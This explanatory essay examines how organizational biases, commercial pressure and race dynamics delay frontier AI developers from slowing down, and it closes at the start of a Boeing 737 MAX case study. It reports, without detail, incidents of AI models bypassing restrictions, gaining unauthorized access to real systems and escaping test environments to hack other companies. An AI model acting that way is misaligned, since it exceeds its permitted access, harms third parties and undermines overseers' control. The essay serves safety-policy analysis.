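# Organizational biases that delay recognizing the need to slow frontier AI development

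## What it means to miss a reason to slow down

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Any of them may have to decide whether to slow down, which can mean pausing a training run, holding back a release, or leaving more time before the next, more capable model. The evidence for such a decision is usually ambiguous, which leaves room for organizational bias, a systematic skew in how an organization gathers, interprets or passes on evidence. Much of what researchers know about these biases comes from accidents in other fields, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Such bias doesn't require bad faith, and people who sincerely want to know whether something is safe may still repeatedly decide to carry on.

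In a hypothetical case, a developer is a few weeks from releasing a model. The model did well on a test of whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, though it may have seen the questions in training. It twice got around a restriction in trial use. Two people on the safety team are uneasy and cannot quite say why. During a security exercise, a copy of the model reached the open internet for an hour, apparently without consequence. Each is a danger signal, an observation more likely if the system is dangerous than if it is safe, but consistent with both.

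In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing its Mythos Preview model. The company thought the errors posed no significant risk in a model of that capability, but that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for stronger models. It put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether findings like these are a reason to slow down depends on how one weighs them.

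### A rule for deciding

A developer should slow down when the probability that the system is dangerous (*p*), multiplied by the harm that slowing would avert (*L*), exceeds the cost of the delay (*C*). In other words, *p* must exceed *C*/*L*. Meteorologists call *C*/*L* the cost-loss ratio and use it to work out how likely rain must be before precautions are worthwhile.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates a similar rule for doctors, from Pauker and Kassirer. Under this rule, a doctor who can do no further tests should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not.

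Suppose, using invented numbers, that delay does 1 unit of harm and averts 10 if the model is dangerous. The threshold is then 1/10, or 10%. (The medical formula gives the same threshold. Slowing a dangerous system has a net benefit of 10 − 1, so *B* is 9, and slowing a safe one loses 1, so *H* is 1, which gives 1/(1 + 9).) Suppose also that the developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. The model then produces a test result that 40% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would produce. Because the result is four times as likely if the model is dangerous, the odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. This is above the threshold, so the developer should slow down.

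Suppose instead that someone at the meeting suggests the test questions may have leaked into the training data, and the group comes to think that 27% of safe models would do this well. The result is now only 1.5 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The odds of danger become 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%, and work continues. Everyone in the room would still agree that the result points toward danger, but they now consider it weaker evidence. With these numbers, work continues whenever the group judges the result less than about 2.1 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

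This kind of bias may delay recognition without preventing it. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise an accurate reader's estimate to about 46%. A reader who understates the likelihood ratio of both signals as 1.5 reaches just under 11%, and so crosses the threshold one signal late. A reader who understates each ratio as 1.2 needs five signals to cross it. The consequences of the delay depend on what the model does in the meantime.

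In practice, developers do not write down likelihood ratios, which makes any bias in them hard to spot. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the safety documentation that Anthropic published with two new models in November, describes the company's risk ratings as "a function of vibes": staff gather a lot of data, the numbers go up, and somebody decides whether they have gone up enough. He adds that this produces good decisions most of the time.

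The rule also leaves out the option of running another test before deciding. Waiting makes sense when the next result is likely to change the estimate a lot and delaying a slowdown would do little harm. A request for more evidence can therefore be reasonable, but it can also be a way to avoid ever deciding.

### Three routes to a missed signal

Distorted beliefs can lead a developer to underestimate a warning sign it has received, as in the example. Motivated reasoning causes this directly, because people scrutinize evidence against the conclusion they want more closely than evidence for it. They look for flaws in a test after a worrying score but not after a reassuring one. Commercial pressure is much of the reason developers want reassuring results.

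Normalization of deviance occurs when people gradually come to accept departures from a standard because no disaster has followed. The tenth odd result then counts for less than the first because the first nine caused no harm. Those nine results are evidence of safety if a dangerous system would have done damage by now, but they provide very little evidence if the danger appears only under rare conditions or in a more capable model.

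Hiring affects a team's starting estimate. If worried people tend not to join, or tend to leave, those who remain may start at 2% when a more mixed group would start at 5%. A full-strength signal then raises their estimate only to about 7.5%, so they can interpret every test result correctly and still not slow down.

A developer can also arrive at the correct 17% but set the threshold in the wrong place. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the medical formula for how heavily the patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease. In the example, a developer that gives the harm of delay twice the weight it should raises its threshold from 10% to 20%, so 17% falls short. Fear of losing customers to a rival can have this effect, and so can escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. The money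 spent on a training run is gone whether or not the company pauses, so it shouldn't affect the decision, but a pause makes it look wasted.

It also matters whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to stop or those who want to continue. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that schedule pressure at NASA had reversed this burden before the *Challenger* launch, so that engineers who wanted to wait had to prove the launch unsafe, and that the same reversal has happened at AI companies. In the terms of the example, a developer that will stop only when someone shows the system is more likely dangerous than not has set its threshold for stopping at 50%. That threshold would be right if the harm were only twice as bad as the delay.

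Before they are under pressure, developers can decide what would make them slow down, for example by publishing a safety framework that states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. A framework helps only if these conditions are definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the AI company Magic's policy as too vague. Magic undertook to delay or pause development "in the worst case" until it had mitigated or contained a dangerous capability, but it gave no explicit threshold for pausing and did not explain what would count as sufficient mitigation. It did firmly commit that if its models passed set benchmark scores before it had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it would halt development until the tests were ready.

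**Evidence that never reaches the decision-maker.** Here the person in charge reasons well from what she knows, but her estimate is still 5% because nobody has told her anything. Sometimes the cause is groupthink, a cohesive group's suppression of doubt for the sake of agreement. It can keep the two uneasy members of the safety team from speaking, and it also distorts the beliefs of those who never hear them. Often, though, nobody is hiding anything, and information fails to reach decision-makers because of how work is divided. This is called structural secrecy. For example, the testers file a report, the product team reads only the summary, and the board sees only a green status box.

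A company can also miss evidence because nobody has read the records that contain it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet through a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment. Anthropic had used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases. It later explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The set included a fourth incident, from January, which nobody in a position to act had known about for about seven months.

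Researchers were listing the relevant biases well before AI companies had incidents to apply them to. Andrew Critch drafted a list in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival, but it was removed after a prospective co-author worried that academic AI researchers would not know the psychology. Critch posted it only in December 2024. He had chosen findings that held up while many psychology experiments were failing to replicate. Three of them affect beliefs: the illusion of control (expecting success more confidently than the odds warrant), optimism bias (thinking oneself less at risk than one's peers) and the mere-exposure effect (coming to like something through contact with it). Two others, scope insensitivity (responding weakly to differences in the size of a harm) and escalation of commitment, distort the threshold for slowing down.

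Some of the research behind Critch's list is extensive, including a meta-analysis of 208 experiments on mere exposure and another of 53 on the illusion of control. But the experiments were not about AI, and the optimism studies concerned risks like cancer, divorce and car accidents, so applying them to a release decision is an inference. Critch was also mostly describing individual minds and development teams. His list omits motivated reasoning and the ways evidence can fail to be passed on.

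Bias can also run toward alarm, and people whose job is to find danger have motives that can push them that way. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is one person's account of concluding that emotionally loaded language had made the danger seem more real than it was. For example, a "self-driving" car seems like a creature with intentions until it is called "pre-driven". In the worked example, a developer that mistook a signal worth 1.5 for one worth 4 would accept a delay costing 1 to avert an expected harm of 0.7, a net loss of 0.3. The opposite mistake saves 1 but gives up 1.7, a net loss of 0.7. This asymmetry comes entirely from the assumption that the harm is ten times the cost of delay.

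### Bias, gambles, concealment and honest error

A developer may carry on for at least four reasons, which look much the same from outside but call for different remedies. A biased developer puts the risk at 7% when the evidence warrants 17%. One that takes a knowing gamble correctly puts the risk at 17% and goes ahead because the gain seems worth it, perhaps because most of the harm would fall on other people. A company that would bear only 3 of the 10 units of harm, and counts nothing else, has a private threshold of 33%. A developer that conceals the risk believes it is 17% but tells the board, the regulator or the public that it is 7%. Finally, a developer may make an honest error, reading the available evidence fairly but turning out to be wrong.

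Barkett and colleagues use an older idea from the study of corporate crime to distinguish bias from a deliberate gamble. This is the "amoral calculator", who breaks a safety norm when the gains outweigh the downsides. Barkett and colleagues think this picture is popular partly because it is comforting to blame bad people. Normalization of deviance can happen without bad people. On their account, the engineers and managers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed it was safe.

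Telling bias from honest error takes evidence about what people believed at the time, which outsiders rarely have. A single case is seldom enough, because biased errors lean the same way while honest ones vary in direction. The missed transcripts are a single case, and Anthropic's explanation that it used a fast automated search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose quickly is plausible. The error was reassuring, but errors that last for months usually are, because people look into false alarms but have no prompt to look into problems they missed.

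Barkett and colleagues propose a test for larger samples. If a company is learning, revisions to its safety policies should follow new safety information, and if it is normalizing deviance, the revisions should follow competitors' moves. They admit the evidence so far fits both explanations.

A dispute over Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The company's safety framework includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research by AI. According to Ajeya Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of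 2".

Anthropic hedged more in a private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate a little under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

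The decision rule is useful here because it depends on the probability of being over the threshold, and a best guess just under the threshold is little guide to that probability. Unless the measurement is very exact, an estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 leaves a nearly one-half chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's belief that it had probably overestimated the figure lowers that chance, but hardly to the level that "not yet" implies.

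Anthropic took the convenient side of a close call, which is what motivated reasoning would produce. The gap between its public and private wording looks like concealment, and it did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It gave an ordinary commercial reason for the redactions, that the information could speed up other developers. There is also a good case for honest uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organizations were significantly unsure what to make of it.

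The disagreement has since narrowed but has not been resolved. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic decided that its November models had not crossed it.

### Recognizing the need and acting on it

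A developer recognizes the need to slow down when it concludes that the probability of danger is high enough to justify doing so. It can reach that conclusion without pausing, withholding a model or waiting. It can also do these things without noticing the danger, for example by holding back a model because it lacks computing power.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic changed its assessment of risk more than it changed its conduct. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It did not plan to release one internal model that appeared stronger than its best existing one, but it was not slowing development broadly. These positions are consistent, since a risk can rise and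 still be below the threshold for slowing down. But the company's tests were also becoming less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, points out that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" with noticeably less conviction because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. When every new model scores close to full marks, the tests no longer help distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

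In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. On November 9 the company released two more capable models (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It may have recognized the need to slow down without acting on it.

But the rule counts only the harm that this developer would avert by slowing, and a company that pauses alone does not avert the harm its rivals would cause anyway. If it would avert only 4 of the 10 units, the threshold rises to 25%, and a 17% chance of danger falls below it. A developer that reasons this way has not missed the signal. It may be right, or it may be knowingly gambling with other people's safety. In either case, better handling of evidence would not change its mind, but an agreement among developers or a law might. However, the 4 is itself an estimate, and the people who make it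 have a reason to prefer a low number.

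## Commercial pressure and motivated reasoning

Commercial pressure can lead a frontier developer to take a risk knowingly, or it can change the company's beliefs about the danger so that it sees no reason to stop. The sums at stake could produce either effect. By the summer of 2026, about 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

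### How a wish becomes a belief

The standard psychological account of how beliefs shift is Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes the wish to be right from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Both can make people think hard. But people who want a particular answer search their memory for facts that support it, apply the rules of evidence that favor it, and believe they have judged impartially. They don't notice that they would have remembered other facts and applied other rules if they had wanted the opposite answer.

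In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference, so the heavy users' doubts probably didn't come just from knowing more about caffeine. The women's reactions also differed only when the article described the risks as serious. Sherman and Kunda then gave people a study in which caffeine either worsened or slowed a disease. Heavy users were more critical of the version in which caffeine worsened the disease, light users were more critical of the version in which it slowed the disease, and both groups objected to the methods.

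Motivation can also affect how much evidence seems enough. Sanitioso and Kunda asked people how many athletic contests they would want to watch before predicting the season's final rankings. Only those who expected watching to be hard work used the sound principle that several contests predict much better than one to conclude that a small sample would be enough. Kunda grants that they may simply have thought harder. A safety team with a release date could similarly find a reasonable-sounding argument that three test runs are enough.

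Kunda argues that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't find one, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. Even the readers with a reason to resist the caffeine study rated its stronger features above its weaker ones. So motivated reasoning should do the most damage where the evidence is ambiguous. The suspicion that test questions leaked into the training data is a good justification because it is often correct. A good justification is much harder to find when a model breaks into another company's computers.

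Many of these experiments have a rival explanation. People may doubt a surprising result because it contradicts what they already know, and a developer whose last six models did no harm has some reason to doubt an alarming test result for the seventh. Kunda accepted that this could explain most studies of how people judge research, but she replied that the few researchers who had tried to rule out the effect of prior beliefs got similar results.

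She also described a partial remedy. In experiments by Philip Tetlock and others, people showed less bias when they expected to justify their judgments to someone else, but only if they knew this before seeing the evidence. A reviewer brought in after the results may therefore be too late to affect how the team has interpreted them.

### Two readings of one case file

Legal disputes allow a cleaner test because researchers can give both sides identical evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a motorcyclist's $100,000 claim against a car driver. Two people, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, read the same case file. Each then decided what settlement would be fair and guessed what a judge who read the same file had awarded. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice the defendants'. Babcock and Loewenstein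 attribute this gap to selective evaluation of the file, and found that the gap made costly deadlock more likely.

These beliefs were sincere. In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) rewarded 98 business students for guessing close to the judge's figure and charged them legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. In the ordinary condition, plaintiffs still guessed about $21,800 higher than defendants, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was about $4,700 and only 4% failed to settle.

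The researchers had earlier tried warning people about the bias, but it didn't help. Participants expected their opponent to be biased and thought they themselves were immune. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated an earlier experiment from the series, in which knowing one's role made deadlock more common, and got largely similar results.

The participants were students playing for course credit, with half an hour to bargain, but their judgments could be checked against a judge's actual ruling. A developer and its critics may read the same safety report and reach opposite conclusions, each sure that the other is biased, with no ruling to show who is right unless something goes badly wrong.

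### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people assumed that Wall Street had known house prices would crash but kept selling mortgage securities for the bonuses, leaving others to bear most of the losses. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this assumption by looking at the homes the bankers bought for themselves. A banker may sell a bad security because of his incentives, but he has every reason to judge the housing market correctly when buying his own home.

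"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace every home bought or sold from 2000 to 2010 by 400 people on the attendance list of the mortgage securities industry's main conference in 2006. Most were vice presidents and managing directors who bought, sold and priced mortgage-backed securities. For comparison, the study also traced 400 stock analysts who worked at similar firms but did not cover homebuilders, and 400 lawyers outside real estate, matched to the bankers by age and location. The analysts were a useful comparison because they also had bonuses to spend.

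If the bankers knew a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones. Their housing investments should have done better than other people's. Any homes they did buy should have been modest for their income, since a crash would end their bonuses.

| | Mortgage bankers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without replacement, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–06 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
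| Second homes and moves to a dearer home, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–06 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Average price of homes bought in 2004–06, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Return on houses and cash, 2000–2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |

The bankers failed all four tests. The widest gap in buying came in 2005, close to the peak, when the bankers bought second homes and traded up far more often than the analysts, especially in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger than in New York. After adjusting for age, Cheng and colleagues found that the bankers' return was 4.5 percentage points below the analysts', though the shortfall against the lawyers could have been chance. Bankers who sold mortgage securities traded their own homes worse than those who bought the securities, though the sellers might have been expected to know the most. Staff of the firms that fared worst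 in the crisis also did worse on their own homes than staff of the firms that fared best.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether bankers might have expected prices to fall but bought homes anyway, planning to leave the loss with the lender. Such bankers would have borrowed more against their homes, or bought in states where lenders cannot pursue a defaulting owner's other assets. The study found little sign of either. The bankers did sell many of their recent purchases in 2007 and 2008, but mainly after losing their jobs.

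The study has limits. The bankers did not have subprime mortgages, so their home purchases and sales show what they thought about house prices in general, not about the loans they were packaging. Some may have bet against housing in ways that property records don't capture. The sample leaves out top executives and covers a single boom. The result also doesn't separate bias from honest error, since Cheng and colleagues allow that someone reasoning rationally from all the information the bankers had might also have missed the bubble.

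A preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) reported that real estate lawyers, who knew property but did not sell mortgage securities, had done better with their own homes than the bankers. This suggests that informed people outside the business could read the signs of the bubble. But the published version does not include this comparison, so it is weak evidence.

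The study is evidence against the idea that bankers in general saw the crash coming and carried on anyway. Bonuses may still have been to blame because, as Cheng and colleagues note, bad incentives can distort beliefs. If that happened here, making bankers hold more of their company's stock would not have been enough, since they were already losing their own money on the same mistake.

The same test would be hard to run on AI developers. A banker who foresaw the crash could protect himself by renting a home instead of owning one, but an AI researcher who foresees a catastrophe can't escape it by changing jobs, so her staying reveals little about what she expects. A company can't escape the catastrophe by leaving the race either, which can make racing rational even for a company that has judged the danger correctly.

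### A race that needs no bias

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the usual starting point for formal models of an AI race. In its model, several teams with different levels of skill compete to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and a disaster is more likely the less care the winner took. Teams skimp on safety even though none of them misjudges anything. The danger can grow with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. It also grows with information about rivals, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take less care.

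In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a newer model in which the competitors are firms in a market. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what they call doom. Reaching AGI first is worth a great deal, and doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

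If more firms share a fixed amount of money and talent, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, the race is so unsafe that the expected value of reaching AGI is negative even for the firm that reaches it, yet the firms still race. In the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) account of the paper, Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

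Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a cutoff. They can make the race safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of the resources on safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Limiting computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous when there are few firms.

In the model, if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its rivals slow down too, and everyone can end up better off, including the firm that went first. This also contradicts the common complaint that no company can slow down alone. But rivals must believe the commitment. If a company only says it would like to slow down, its rivals won't respond, because it could still continue at full speed.

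Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also find that the advantage of being first leads firms to deploy too early, but in their model some firms wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. The standard theory of investment predicts that extreme uncertainty would make both countries wait, and Tan attributes their haste to each one's fear that the other will get there first.

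Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the label and lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. An invented example with two companies shows why that estimate matters. The winner gets a prize worth 100, and each company loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. Companies moving at the same pace have an even chance of winning, while a company that races alone has a 90% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both go slowly. In the first column it rises to 20% if one races and 30% if both do, and in the second to 40% and 50%. Each entry is one company's expected payoff.

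| What the two companies do | Racing adds some risk | Racing adds a lot of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 35 | 35 |
| It races, its rival goes slowly | 52 | 14 |
| It goes slowly, its rival races | −12 | −34 |
| Both race | 5 | −25 |

When racing adds some risk, a company does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so an agreement to go slowly needs penalties. When racing adds a lot of risk, a company does better by racing only if its rival races. If it could verify that its rival was going slowly, it would want to go slowly too. If it can't, both may race even though they expect a loss, because going slowly alone would be worse.

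The race explanation and the bias explanation therefore interact. A company that underestimates how much risk racing adds will mistake the other game for a prisoner's dilemma, and may cheat on an agreement that serves its own interest. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. If that is right, all three mistakes favor speed. A fair-minded analyst could make any one of them, but all three together seem less likely to be accidental.

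### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed a September call for a slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

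Development continued in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days after that, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. Anthropic went public ten days after releasing its November models. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reported that the company sold about $81 billion of shares and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

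Failure to recognize that advanced AI is dangerous explains little of the delay in slowing AI development, because people at the companies building it have acknowledged the danger. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%, and that the company is "not clearly on track" to a solution for superintelligence. He wrote this in support of a colleague who had just resigned.

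The companies may still be late to recognize that a particular model is a reason to slow down now. In their statements, they tend to describe the need to slow down as slightly in the future. Pachocki said scaling can't go on "for much longer", Altman said "we may have to" pace development, and in August Anthropic thought its research had not *yet* sped up twofold. A company nearing a real threshold would make such statements, but so would one that moves its threshold whenever it gets close. A company loses little by issuing an abstract warning, but it loses a release if it decides the next model is too dangerous. Motivated reasoning would probably affect mainly that decision, where more money is at stake and there is more room for argument.

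Unlike bias, the race models explain why companies would ask for rules while competing at full speed. Bueno de Mesquita said in the Harris School's account that firms may favor common constraints because such constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. On this view, companies mean it when they call for rules, though they are also racing in earnest. Their response to a proposed rule that would bind them all would test this explanation.

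AI companies have a mixed record on supporting measures that would make it easier to slow down. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed that the government be able to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both measures would put some burden on Anthropic. But in September Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company may oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, and audits don't themselves limit the pace of development. But audits can help verify that a rival has slowed down, so a company that wanted a way out of the race would have reason to want them.

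David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead. He may be partly right, but that doesn't make the plan bad. In the Chicago model, fewer competitors make the race safer, so a rule that kept newcomers out could both enrich Anthropic and reduce the danger. The share sale is also weak evidence of motive, since a company trapped in a race needs capital as much as a greedy one does. But the sale gives staff who hold shares more to gain from believing that the next model is safe.

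Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". As long as the government holds this view, a company risks little by asking for a binding slowdown, since it is unlikely to get one.

The calls seem to result more from a collective trap than from late recognition, though OpenAI's lobbying suggests that some of the companies are not trying very hard to escape it. Bias is more likely in the companies' assessments of their own models, which have to be checked one at a time.

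### Staying at the frontier to do good

Anthropic and its supporters have a further reason to keep developing frontier AI. If a careful company stops, less careful ones take its customers, researchers and influence over policy. By continuing, it can study the most capable models, show that precautions are affordable, and be in the lead when it matters.

A careful company's argument for staying in the race can be sound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the winner would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful company dropped out. If the company stays, it has a 25% chance of winning, and its own system would carry a risk of only 10%. Staying then lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%, provided that its rivals behave as before. But a strong extra competitor gives them a reason to hurry. Once the risk from their systems passes about 23%, staying increases the overall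 risk. If the company has underestimated the risk from its own system, and the true figure is 15%, staying does harm once the rivals' figure passes about 22%.

The argument for a cautious company joining the race depends on how much more careful it is than its rivals and how little it speeds them up, and the company is poorly placed to judge either. In Babcock's study, people assigned the plaintiff's role could not read a case file fairly even when they were rewarded for doing so. Staff at several competing companies may each believe that theirs is the responsible one, and they can't all be right. The strongest support for the argument comes from the Chicago model, in which adding a cautious competitor can make the race safer, but that competitor is a public project designed to put safety ahead of speed.

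The argument for keeping a careful company at the front is also convenient. It supports what a company would do if it cared only about money, and no discovery about the danger has to count against it, because greater danger seems to make such a company more necessary. A company could reduce the suspicion of motivated reasoning by saying in advance what it would give up for safety once it had a lead, and which findings would make it stop even if its rivals did not. Without such commitments, the argument amounts to the one Elon Musk gave in June 2025, after years of warning about AI, when he said "I'd rather be a participant" in something that was happening whether or not he took part.

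*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that researchers' reasons for building dangerous AI have changed. Researchers now often say that China will otherwise build it first, but people did not give this reason when OpenAI began. Keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons for it is a common sign of motivated reasoning. It isn't proof, since the reason may have changed because Chinese companies, which were not close competitors in 2015, are now.

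Yudkowsky and Soares think the logic of the race explains only part of what the companies do. They put more weight on optimism and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risks. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%, whereas engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives who talk about extinction don't believe it the way they believe they should look before crossing a road. If so, a developer can state the right probability and still not act as though it were true. Neither the race models nor Kunda's account describes that case well.

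### Are the warnings advertising?

A skeptic may say that this takes the warnings too seriously, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also making it more appealing to investors. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are extremely worried about AI, accept some of this. They suspect that in 2015 talk of a world-ending danger could get a talented executive attention and tens of millions of dollars, from funders who perhaps believed in the danger more sincerely than he did. The warnings of 2026 did not obviously scare investors, and Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading.

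Some warnings make much better advertising than others. When Anthropic announced in April that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, it was both warning the public and advertising the model. Hubinger's remark that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence doesn't promote its products, and neither does OpenAI's disclosure in July that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. Admissions that a company can't control what it has built hurt its business, so they are better evidence of what its people believe.

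A warning made for profit may still be accurate. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its models were dangerous, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Skeptics can reasonably ignore such a warning, but they can't conclude from it that the models are safe. Inside the company, the risk is that staff also come to see its warnings as marketing and stop asking whether a particular warning is true.

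## The Boeing 737 MAX, before and after the first crash

Outsiders can rarely check how AI companies judge their own models. Boeing's judgments about the 737 MAX are easier to examine because investigators read the company's emails after two of the planes crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

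The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Democratic staff wrote it, and committee Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff knew about the crashes when they chose which emails to quote, and any large engineering project produces some worried emails. But much of their case rests on Boeing's own documents.

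### The promise of no simulator training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It put larger engines on a design that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had first certified in 1967. Boeing told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without time in a flight simulator. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

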